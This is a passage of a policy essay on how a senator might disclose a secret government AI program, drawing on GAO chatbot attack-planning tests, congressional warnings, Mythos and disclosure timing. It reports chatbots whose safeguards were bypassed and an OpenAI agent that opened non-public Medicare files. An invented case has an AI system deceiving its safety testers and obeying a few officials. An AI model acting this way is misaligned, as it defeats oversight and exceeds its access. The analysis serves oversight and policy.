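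GAO named the four companies' products but called them Platforms A to D in the results, so readers can't tell which one planned what. A table records that Platform A suggested "specific hotel and major U.S. city," without naming either. The report also contains a redacted attack timeline, an altered version of an image one platform generated, and a simulation of another's target map. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, explained in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that the investigators left out their prompts and the "recipes" for the attacks. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that they also withheld their methods for bypassing the safeguards because they were concerned that others could reproduce the tests.

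Since readers couldn't repeat the tests, GAO had to give them other reasons to believe the results. Its investigators consulted experts, visited sites and did their own research. Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had looked at the recipe and confirmed that it would detonate. GAO called the plans "largely viable" but disclosed faults including inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match a scheduled event. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO also said success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied. A senator could do the same by naming the kind of expert who checked the records and admitting what the expert was unsure about.

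GAO also printed the companies' objections in full. Anthropic argued that without a comparison to people working without AI, the tests couldn't show how much a chatbot helps an attacker. GAO agreed that the comparison would be useful but said it was beyond the scope of the work. The investigators had used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so OpenAI wanted a clearer separation between their contributions and ChatGPT's. Withholding the prompts protected the public but also weakened the evidence, because readers can't settle that dispute without them.

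Withholding the method also made repairs harder. Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI could do more because it was able to review 325 of ChatGPT's responses and rerun the underlying requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the newer model refused more often and gave safer answers, but GAO did not verify this. The flu board's mistake was having no way to give the details to the people who could use them, whereas in this case at least some of those people had them.

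The anonymity might not be perfect. There are 24 ways to match four products to four letters. Scripps News reports that both platforms in the electrical grid tests later removed some of the information they had given. If a reader could find out which two products remove information this way, only four of the 24 matches would remain possible. Identifying a product wouldn't help anyone build a bomb, but a would-be attacker would then know where to start.

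GAO also published a finding that a cautious editor might have cut. According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information wasn't new, but the platforms turned it into viable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. A would-be attacker can learn from this, and from the statement that common bypass techniques worked, that the shortcut is easy. That kind of remark caught al-Zawahiri's attention in 1999. Yet speed was the finding that gave Congress a reason to act, and GAO could hardly have warned about it without stating it. Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" over releasing the research at all, and that keeping quiet would have been like putting one's head in the sand.

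The warning reached Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the report and was about to chair the Senate's homeland security committee. She promised that one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress would be on AI safety. But FedScoop reported two drone attacks on the grid, while GAO's table lists one drone attack and one with firearms. The senator disclosing the AGI program should expect reporters to make similar mistakes, and a short text gives them fewer opportunities.

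### Two existing rules for separating danger from detail

Intelligence agencies already write some reports so that they can share part of the text more widely than the rest. An analyst puts the substance in a section called a tearline, which omits the sources and methods so that people with lower clearances or officials in allied countries can use it. Intelligence Community Directive 209, from 2012, sets out the practice for American agencies. A tearline might report that a group plans to attack a port without revealing that the warning came from a tapped phone.

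The senator could ask the Pentagon for a tearline version of the briefing. This would be quicker than drafting one alone, and an analyst would know which details could expose a source. But the agency that wrote the briefing would decide what to include. In the worked case, its managers might remove the deceptions or the officials' names and call them sensitive methods. The senator should compare the tearline with the briefing and ask for a reason for each missing fact. Most tearlines go to other officials, so one that is safe to send to an ally may still be too detailed for the public.

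California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety documents. They may redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe the character of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

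The law doesn't apply to a senator or a Pentagon program, but its conditions transfer well. The qualification about the reasons for secrecy would let the senator say "where it is" without mentioning the gap in the site's security. The duty to keep the original also matters, because an investigator can check the public version against it. The senator can't keep classified records at home, so the original should stay in the committee's secure files, with a second copy at the inspector general's office in case the committee's chair is hostile. The senator should be wary of SB 53's exception for trade secrets, because the company that supplies the program's engineers could use it to hide embarrassing test results, and its commercial interests are a poor reason to keep a danger from the public.

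### A text for the worked case

The draft below is invented, like the rest of the case. It assumes that private steps have failed and that the senator has since obtained test records confirming the deceptions and a document proving the arrangement with the named officials.

> The Defense Department has a secret program to build artificial general intelligence. Test records show that its AI system twice deceived the people checking it for dangerous behavior, and nobody told their superiors. The system is helping to develop its successor. Documents show that its developers built it to obey a few individuals, even when their orders break the law. I am withholding how the system works, where it is and who those individuals are, because those details could help someone copy, steal or control it. The committee has the full evidence. The Secretary of Defense should pause the program until independent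 experts with clearances have examined it.

Each omission needs its own reason, and most of the missing details still need to reach someone.

| Left out | Why | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| The budget | It shows rivals how serious the government is and adds little to the warning | The defense committees |
| How much of the research the system does | An exact share would tell rivals how well the approach works | Cleared experts |
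| The training method | A capable laboratory could start copying it | Cleared experts, if they need it to assess the deceptions |
| How and when the system deceived its testers | The details could reveal how the evaluators work and what the system can do | Cleared experts first, then other developers |
| The site and the gap in its security | Both would help a thief or saboteur | Whoever can close the gap, at once |
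| The individuals' names | A foreign service could blackmail or impersonate them | An investigator with a clearance |
| The company | Its published research and former staff could point to the method | The defense committees |
| The time until the next version | A rival or saboteur would learn how long it has | Anyone deciding on a pause |
| The technical briefer | The program's managers could retaliate | The inspector general, if the briefer agrees |

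The text may still reveal the briefer's identity, because few people knew about the deceptions and the managers can look up who attended the session. Citing the test records protects the briefer only if the committee formally demanded them along with many other records, so that the request didn't point to one conversation. The senator should warn the briefer before speaking and help arrange whistleblower protection.

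The last sentence names the Secretary of Defense because the Secretary can pause the program without a vote. If the Secretary is one of the people the system obeys, the sentence should instead be a request that Congress cut off the program's money. The words "a few individuals" are deliberately vague about rank, but reporters will immediately ask whether the president is one of them. A senator who answers "no" for some officials and declines to answer for others will soon reveal who the individuals are, so the only safe reply is to decline every time.

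The sentence about the successor carries the most technical risk, even if it omits the exact share of the work. If the expert readers put a much higher probability on the right method after reading it, the senator should remove it before anyone outside the test sees the draft. The draft would still report deception and personal control, but it would give voters less reason to think Congress must act within months.

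## Warning the public without giving details

A bare warning is a public statement that a serious secret danger exists, with almost no details. The senator in the worked case might prefer one to the risk-only text because it seems to keep the secret while meeting the duty to warn. It also looks legally safer because it reveals so little. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can still punish them for revealing classified information.

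Members of Congress made well-known statements of this kind in 2011, 2024 and 2026. The public learned the facts behind the 2011 statement after two years and those behind the 2024 statement within a day. It still knows only some of the facts behind the 2026 statement.

### The Patriot Act warnings of 2011

On May 26, 2011, the Senate was about to extend parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. Ron Wyden of Oregon told the Senate that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." Mark Udall of Colorado gave a similar warning. Both were Democrats on the Intelligence Committee, so they knew the interpretation but could not describe it in public.

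They proposed an amendment that would have required the attorney general to publish the government's reading of the law. They withdrew it in return for a promise of a committee hearing, and the Senate passed the extension the same day by 72 votes to 23.

For two years, almost nobody outside the government could check what the two senators had said. Some commentators guessed that the secret involved tracking phones' locations. The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the interpretation, but neither got it. Justice Department officials compared the law to ordinary grand jury subpoenas, and the senators could only reply that the comparison was misleading. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No,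 sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was wrong but did not feel free to contradict it in public.

On June 5, 2013, The Guardian published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The government had persuaded the court that practically every American's call records could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Clapper confirmed the program the next day. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the Patriot Act did not authorize the program, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

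Wyden and Udall were right that the public misunderstood the law, but only partly right in predicting that people would be angry. In a Pew poll taken within days of the leak, 56 percent of Americans called the phone tracking acceptable and 41 percent did not. By early 2014, a majority disapproved. The warnings had prompted lawsuits and given Congress two years to ask questions, yet the law changed only after a leaked document let people judge the program for themselves.

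### Turner's "serious national security threat"

On February 14, 2024, Representative Mike Turner, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, announced that his committee had given every member of Congress access to information about a "serious national security threat." He asked President Biden to declassify all of it so that Congress, the administration and American allies could discuss a response. He didn't name a country or a weapon, or say how soon anything might happen.

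Within hours, news organizations reported that the threat was a Russian anti-satellite weapon. Early reports differed on whether it would carry a nuclear weapon or run on nuclear power. The next day, White House spokesman John Kirby confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite capability. He said that Russia had not deployed it and that it posed no immediate danger to anyone.

Critics thought Turner had frightened people for nothing and put intelligence sources at risk. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said he was surprised because he had already arranged to brief House members of the Gang of Eight the following day. Kirby said intelligence officials had serious concerns about declassifying the material broadly and had thought talking to Russia privately first would work better. A Republican colleague, Andy Ogles, asked for an investigation and suggested that Turner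 had issued the warning to help pass aid to Ukraine and renew a surveillance law.

Turner defended himself by saying he had feared the administration was sleepwalking into a crisis. He could also point out that his committee had voted 23 to 1 to share the information with other members. After Sullivan's briefing, he said he believed the administration was taking the threat very seriously.

In April, the United States put a resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit to the UN Security Council, where 13 members voted for it and Russia vetoed it. Turner's statement probably made that easier, since diplomats could now discuss the threat openly. But the administration might have done the same without it, more slowly and with less risk to its sources. No public evidence shows that the United States lost a source because of the statement, although a government would have good reason to hide such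 a loss.

### Warner's remark about Mythos

Mark Warner spoke about Mythos at an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026. Mythos is an AI model so good at finding software flaws that its developer, Anthropic, gave only selected partners access to it. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Warner said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source.

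Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of Warner's remark, in which he said "thank God it was Anthropic" and argued against relying on voluntary testing alone. He wanted the government to require tests before a less careful company built something similar, and did not intend to announce a breach. But he did not say which systems were involved, what "broke into" meant, or whether the NSA had run the test itself. Nobody in the room was likely to clear this up. The committee's page for the hearing, Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute.

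The Economist article that quoted the remark on June 14 attracted little notice at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, much as Johnson's remark had in 1949. About a week later the quote spread widely on social media, where people turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, responded that readers should not take the words literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. He also said "it was a mistake not to have added caveats," as quoted in Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

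On June 23, twelve days after the hearing, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run a testing exercise together and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stressed the same distinction and noted that nobody had claimed any real system was compromised.

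The official's account weakens Warner's but doesn't flatly contradict it, because Mythos could have exploited the flaws later in the exercise. Both accounts are secondhand or anonymous. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) reports that the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and that the White House and the Defense Department did not immediately reply to questions. The blog post's "credible reading," that the exercise was run on replicas of the classified networks, is a guess.

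Warner doesn't appear to have corrected the remark, but he used milder language afterward. In a July 21 speech, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), he told the Senate only that advanced models can "help identify cyber vulnerabilities," and he introduced a bill to require testing. In November, an NSA communications system went down during a run of outages that raised fears of a cyberattack. WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* quotes Warner as again saying that AI made it possible to "identify vulnerabilities" very quickly. Clayton said in the same article that institutions including the NSA were patching flaws, which fits the official's account, though Clayton did not mention the Mythos test.

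### The three cases compared

| | Wyden and Udall, 2011 | Turner, 2024 | Warner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they said | The government secretly reads the law in a way that would anger people | A serious national security threat exists | Mythos broke into almost all classified systems within hours |
| What they withheld | The interpretation and the program built on it | The country, the weapon and the timing | Which systems, how, and under what test conditions |
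| Who confirmed or denied it | Officials disputed it until the leak, then confirmed the program | The White House confirmed part of it | An unnamed official gave a narrower account; the NSA declined to comment |
| What followed | The law passed that day; Congress changed it four years later | Public diplomacy and a vetoed UN resolution | A viral false claim and a testing bill |
| Time until the facts came out | Two years | Hours for reports, a day for confirmation | Twelve days for a partial account; the rest still appears to be secret |

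The number of people with access does not explain these delays. The executive branch had offered members of both chambers a classified account of the phone program before the 2011 vote, yet the program stayed secret for two more years. The secret behind Turner's statement came out within hours.

A likelier explanation is that only the 2011 Patriot Act warning threatened to embarrass the officials who could confirm it. It accused the government itself, so officials who knew the facts had strong reason to stay quiet. Turner was warning about Russia, and officials could calm the public by explaining that the weapon was not in use. The AGI program is more like the Patriot Act case, because the facts would embarrass the people best placed to confirm them.

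### How a bare warning would fail for the AGI program

Suppose the senator says only, "I have learned of a grave danger in a secret government AI program." The administration could deny it or decline to comment, and nobody outside could tell whether the senator was right. Colleagues who wanted to avoid a fight with the president would have an excuse to wait for evidence. The system might finish building its successor before any evidence emerged, and a two-year delay like the one before Snowden's leak would be far too long.

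Suppose, in the rough formula from earlier, that the program has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose also that the bare warning removes 3 percent of that danger, or 0.3 percentage points, but adds 0.2 points by confirming that a program exists. It then reduces the risk by 0.1 points overall, compared with 1.2 points for the risk-only text in the same example. To match that, the bare warning would have to remove 14 percent of the danger, almost as much as the 15 percent assumed for the risk-only text. These numbers are invented, but someone who prefers the bare warning has to explain why people would act on it almost as readily as on a statement of what went wrong.

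A bare warning can also alarm people without giving them anything to do. Turner asked the president to declassify the information, but voters who read his statement could not tell whether to expect a war, a blackout or nothing. Speaker Mike Johnson had to assure the public that there was no need for alarm. The AGI warning might lead people to blame a private company, or to demand that the United States develop the unnamed technology before China does. The officials the system obeys would understand the warning much better than the public, and they could begin hiding evidence before investigators knew what to look for.

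Reporters would also try to find the missing facts. They would know which committee the senator sat on and could ask former employees of AI companies who had recently taken jobs they wouldn't discuss. The people most willing to talk might be the program's defenders, who could say that the system does most of its own research and keeps the country ahead of China. That would reveal fact 2, the one a rival would most like to confirm, and leave out the deceptions.

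Some of the supplied details would be wrong. Warner said "our classified systems," which headline writers changed to the NSA's systems. NDTV Profit's *Mythos Jitters* attributed the claim to Rudd himself, at a briefing on June 11, while Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* said Warner made his remark in testimony to the Intelligence Committee. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, told Straight Arrow that corrections often don't reach the people who believed the original claim.

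People also used the remark to explain events that no one has shown were connected to it. The day after the hearing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Virtual Uncle took Warner's remark as evidence that the government feared the model's hacking ability itself, which Anthropic could not patch. Warner and four other senators gave a different explanation in an August letter. According to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the order cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak," a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

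Even a vague claim can help an adversary. If a foreign intelligence service believed Warner, it would have more reason to try AI models on American classified networks. It might not need Mythos to do so. In a letter the Associated Press describes, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks.

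### What makes a thin warning credible

Signers from both parties would help because they have different reasons to exaggerate. Wyden and Udall were both Democrats, and so were all five senators who signed the August letter. Turner's committee was nearly unanimous about sharing the information, but he issued the statement alone, so critics could discuss his motives instead of the threat. Agreement between the parties can also undercut a warning. In 2024 Warner and Marco Rubio, then the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded to Turner with a joint statement that said their committee had been following the issue from the start and urged caution about sources and methods. Before speaking, the senator should therefore find out what the leaders of the other defense committees would say, since a joint statement from two of them could quickly end public interest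 in the warning.

Cleared outside reviewers can check whether the secret evidence supports the claim, which voters can't do. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members could read the classified records, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A majority of the board also concluded that the program lacked a sound legal basis. The board had no members in 2011, so Wyden and Udall could not have asked it to back them up. In the worked case, the reviewers should not work for the program or its contractor, and at least one should know how to test AI systems.

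The warning also needs a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. "You will be stunned" predicts how other people will feel, and the 2013 polls show how hard that is to judge. Warner's claim was easier to test because he said "broke into" and "hours." An official could reply that the model had found flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The reply embarrassed Warner a little but gave the public new information.

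The senator could easily repeat Warner's mistake, because the account of the deceptions is also secondhand. The records might show only a badly designed test, just as "broke into" may have meant "found flaws in." The senator should use the strongest verb the records support. If there are no records yet, a warning without details would be a bad solution, because readers couldn't see how little evidence there is.

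A request to declassify should name a document, an official and a date. Turner named the president but asked for everything, which made it easy for intelligence officials to object. A narrower request can succeed. In April 2021 Wyden and Martin Heinrich, another Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked the heads of the intelligence agencies to declassify the privacy board's review of a secret CIA program that collected data in bulk. Ten months later the government released their letter and part of the board's material, with heavy redactions. The August letter on AI models was also specific. It contained nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. However, none of the questions concerned the Mythos test, so even a full reply might not have shown what happened.

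If the executive branch refuses, the Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to release classified information that it holds under Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee in 1976. If the president objects, the full Senate can decide. A defense committee has no equivalent rule, so the senator would need the Intelligence Committee's cooperation or a vote of the whole Senate.

A history of accurate warnings also helps. Wyden turned out to be right about the Patriot Act, and reporters have paid closer attention to his cryptic warnings since. A senator who has never given such a warning could partly make up for this with a sealed record that others can later open and check against the warning.

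### A thin warning for the worked case

Each of these features makes a warning less bare. The invented text below assumes the senator has obtained the test records and found a colleague from the other party to sign.

> We belong to different parties and have read the same classified records. They show that a Defense Department program has a serious safety problem that its managers did not report to their superiors. Two scientists with clearances, both from outside the program, have read the records and agree. We ask the Secretary of Defense to declassify that finding within 30 days, without the technical details, and to pause the work until the inspector general has reviewed it.

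The inspector general could prove the text wrong by finding no such problem in the records, or by finding that the managers had reported it. If the committee has not arranged access for outside scientists, the senators should delete the sentence about that access and not replace it with stronger adjectives. They should also leave out the system's obedience to named officials, because even a vague reference would alert those officials.

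The text does not mention AI, but after the autumn of 2026 reporters would probably guess immediately that AI was the subject. The senators would have to decline to comment on every guess, as they would on questions about the officials' names. The text also gives voters little idea of why the problem is urgent, so it is better suited to members of Congress, who can ask to see the records. Turner's statement also worked best for members, because he was announcing that all of them could now read the intelligence. The senator should therefore ask the chair to open the records to the full committee before the warning goes out, so that colleagues have something to read.

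Before releasing even this much, the senator should take the same precautions for the site and the technical briefer as with the risk-only text, because reporters could find either within hours. The senator should also have the risk-only text ready, so that if a newspaper identifies the program that evening and describes it as America's lead over China, the senator can publish an accurate account of the deceptions the same night.

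## Choosing the time of release

A senator who has finished the text still has to choose when to release it. Waiting gives rivals time to work out some of the withheld facts, after which publishing those facts does less harm. But it also gives the program's AI system time to improve. The best date therefore depends on how fast rivals work out the facts and how fast the system improves, and it differs among the six facts.

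### How fast a secret loses its value

Nobody has measured how long a rival would need to rediscover a secret program's methods. The closest public estimates compare closed AI models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

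Epoch combined many test scores into one index. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. This method counted close scores in the open models' favor. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. Epoch warns that the true gap may be even larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their most capable systems.

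*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on tasks that test a single skill, and one released almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against a whole network. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI, a US government body that also tests AI models, likewise found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of a February 2026 model, though its overall ability was closer to that of a model from December 2025.

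The gap may have stopped shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for hacking, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder reports that another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in joint tests by AISI and CAISI but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

A secret program could keep its lead for longer than these figures suggest. Competitors can buy access to most closed models and train on their answers, but no outsider can query the system in the worked case. A rival could also match its scores without finding its training method. But a spy could steal the method tomorrow, and a state with its own secret program might already have it. Four to seven months is a starting guess for how long the method would stay valuable, and the senator should replace it with any better estimate from counterintelligence officials.

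### How fast the danger grows

The usual measure of progress in AI systems that work independently is the "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research nonprofit METR, defines it by how long tasks take a human expert. If a system has a 50 percent time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The system usually finishes much sooner than the expert would.

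AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks AI models can complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview was included. In February 2026, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months on its own hacking tasks, but two new models then far exceeded that trend. Other estimates show slower growth. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 for hacking, and METR (2026) gives about seven months for its original data from 2019 to 2025.

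AISI cautions that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work.

A system that can do tasks twice as long may be hardly more dangerous, or it may have just become able to escape its testers' control. The change can also come suddenly. During its testing, AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, and that version became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. In the worked case, where the system does most of its own research, progress could be faster than any of these trends.

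The table compares the two rates for a rival that would find the training method by itself in six months.

| Delay before publishing | Time the method would save the rival | Length of task the system can do, if it doubles every 4 months | The same, if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 1 month | 5 months | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
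| 6 months | None | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

The rough formula used earlier can show how waiting affects the choice of text. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, full disclosure lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points and the risk-only text lowered it by 1.2. Suppose that each month of waiting removes a tenth of either text's initial good and a sixth of its initial harm. After six months, full disclosure would lower the risk by 0.8 points and the risk-only text by 0.6. Waiting helps full disclosure because most of its harm comes from helping rivals, but full disclosure never becomes as good as releasing the risk-only text on the first day.

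These monthly rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that someone fixes the site's security within the six months. Still, it supports releasing the warning as soon as the test records confirm the deceptions, and keeping the training method secret at least until rivals have it.

### A fixed deadline

For decades, software researchers have used deadlines to decide when to publish dangerous facts. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a date to publish it, typically about 90 days later. The maker then has time to write a fix but also has a strong reason not to delay.

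Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally waits another 30 days to publish the details if the maker issues a fix within the first 90. This gives users time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days to fix it. In 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw to the maker, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. Such an announcement works better than most bare warnings because readers know that the evidence is coming.

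Setting a deadline for disclosure works only if the maker can remove the danger. The Pentagon can close the gap in the site's security, but it can't make a published training method harmless. The senator should therefore set deadlines for the warning but not for releasing the training method.

A repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Hurried building work at the program's site could be just as revealing. The senator should therefore ask for security work at several sites, and wait until it is finished before publishing anything that might help people identify the program's site.

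Ninety days is probably too long in the worked case, because if the system needs three months to build its next version, that version would be finished at about the time the deadline expires. Shorter waits are common once the facts are settled. For example, GAO released its report on AI-planned attacks 33 days after the date on its cover.

A senator also can't threaten to publish as freely as a software researcher can. Telling the Secretary of Defense to pause the program by Friday or read about it in the newspaper would look like blackmail and invite the administration to cut off the senator's access. A safer approach is to tell the Secretary when the senator will ask the full committee to demand the records. The Secretary still faces a deadline, but the senator has every right to take the next step.

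### A trigger

The senator could instead decide to publish if a particular event occurs. The timing would then depend on the danger, so the program's secrets could stay protected while it was run responsibly, and the senator wouldn't have to wait for a set date if it got worse.

The senator might miss the obvious trigger for release, a second failure that the program's managers conceal, because word of it would get out only if the concealment failed. Suppose the system deceives its testers four more times, and the senator has a one-in-four chance of hearing about each incident. There is then a 32 percent chance that the senator hears about none of them.

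Events that the managers can't hide make better triggers. They could include:

- the Pentagon missing a date for handing over the test records;
- the managers refusing to let the inspector general in;
- the program starting to train its next version before anyone outside has examined the two deceptions;
- the managers moving or dismissing the technical briefer.

Another solution is for the inspector general to confirm to the committee in writing, every two weeks, that the testers have reported no new deception and that their records are complete. If a statement failed to arrive, the committee would meet. This would make concealment harder, because someone would have to write a false statement instead of saying nothing.

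Managers who know what would trigger disclosure may try to avoid it, for example by calling the next deception a "test anomaly" or running fewer tests. The senator should therefore agree on a written definition of the trigger with a colleague from the other party. Both of them should judge whether the event has happened, and they should set a date after which they will act even if it hasn't.

### A schedule set by law

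Congress has sometimes written the date of release into law. The President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992 required federal agencies to collect their records on the killing, with a presumption that the public should see them immediately. An agency could hold back a record only with clear and convincing evidence of a specific harm, such as exposing an intelligence agent who still needed protection or a spying method still in use, putting a living informant at substantial risk, invading someone's privacy without good reason, betraying a promise of confidentiality, or revealing how the Secret Service currently protects people.

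An independent five-member board judged these claims until 1998, though the president could overrule its decisions on executive branch records. When the board postponed the release of part of a record, it had to name a time or an event after which release might be appropriate. It opened tens of thousands of records in about four years.

Everything else was due by October 26, 2017, 25 years after the Act became law, unless the president certified that an identifiable harm outweighed the public interest. On that day President Trump released some of the records and gave the agencies another six months. In April 2018 he gave them until October 2021. President Biden postponed the release to December 2022, partly because the pandemic had slowed the agencies' reviews, and then to June 2023, when he made what he called his final certification. A few thousand records still had redactions. Trump ordered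 full release in January 2025. The tens of thousands of pages released that March contained the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, some of whom were still alive.

The Act worked while an independent board made the decisions. After the board closed, agencies that wanted more time only had to persuade the president, and missing the date carried no penalty. The 2025 release shows that a long delay doesn't guarantee a careful release.

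In July 2023 Schumer and a Republican senator, Mike Rounds, proposed a similar law for unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term for UFOs. Their UAP Disclosure Act would have created a nine-member review board and opened each record within 25 years of its creation unless the president certified a reason to wait. That December, Congress approved a records collection at the National Archives but dropped the board. Attempts to restore it over the next two years failed.

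A similar law for government AI would have to work in months. It could require managers to report any deception of evaluators to the inspector general within days, and require the inspector general to publish an unclassified summary within 90 days. A postponement could expire after 30 days unless the president renewed it in writing. Congress could debate all this without admitting that any program exists. But the president could veto the law, and even a willing Congress would probably take too long to help the senator in the worked case. It would be more useful to legislators who learn of similar problems later.

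### A sealed proof

A sealed proof lets someone show later what they knew today. It uses a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same document always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover the document from its fingerprint, or to write a second document with the same fingerprint. A person can therefore publish the fingerprint now and the document later, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the two match.

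When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found still had no fix. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explained that it would be irresponsible to describe those flaws, and acknowledged that leaving them out made its claims hard to verify. It therefore included 15 cryptographic fingerprints of reports and attack programs, with a promise to replace each one with the document itself within 135 days of telling the software's maker.

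The promise is hard to check because the article doesn't say when Anthropic reported each flaw. The documents were still sealed in mid-July, but that didn't break the promise, since the time limit even for a flaw reported on April 7 would not have expired until August 20. A senator who seals a document should publish its opening date alongside its fingerprint.

A fingerprint also doesn't show whether a document is true. Carlini and colleagues concede that readers can't tell whether their files are empty. The senator's fingerprint would prove only that the account existed on a certain day. That would still be useful if the administration later claimed that the senator had invented the deceptions after a public row about something else.

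One technical mistake that could spoil the proof is sealing a document that others can guess. Suppose the document is one sentence saying that the system obeys two named officials, and a foreign service can guess the wording. If there are 300 plausible officials, there are 44,850 possible pairs, and a laptop could fingerprint every version in about a second and find the one that matches. Adding a long random number to the document before sealing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret too.

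The second mistake is to seal everything under one fingerprint. A redacted copy has a different fingerprint from the original, so the senator couldn't prove the deceptions without also revealing the training method. The test records, the document about the named officials and the description of the method each need their own fingerprint, so that the senator can reveal one without revealing the others.

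The fingerprint needn't attract attention. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a combined fingerprint of its customers' records in the small notices of The New York Times, where almost no one who saw it knew what it meant. The senator could publish a fingerprint in a similar way while the private steps are still under way.

### OpenAI and the Medicare files

A recent case shows how easily delays before disclosure add up. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files at Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. The company later said its response had not been good enough.

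Two delays made up the roughly three months. The longer one was probably the time before anyone at OpenAI noticed, which only better monitoring could have shortened, not a publication deadline. The other delay, from discovery to notification, lasted between 10 and 40 days, and OpenAI could have avoided most of it. By comparison, European data protection law generally gives an organization 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach.

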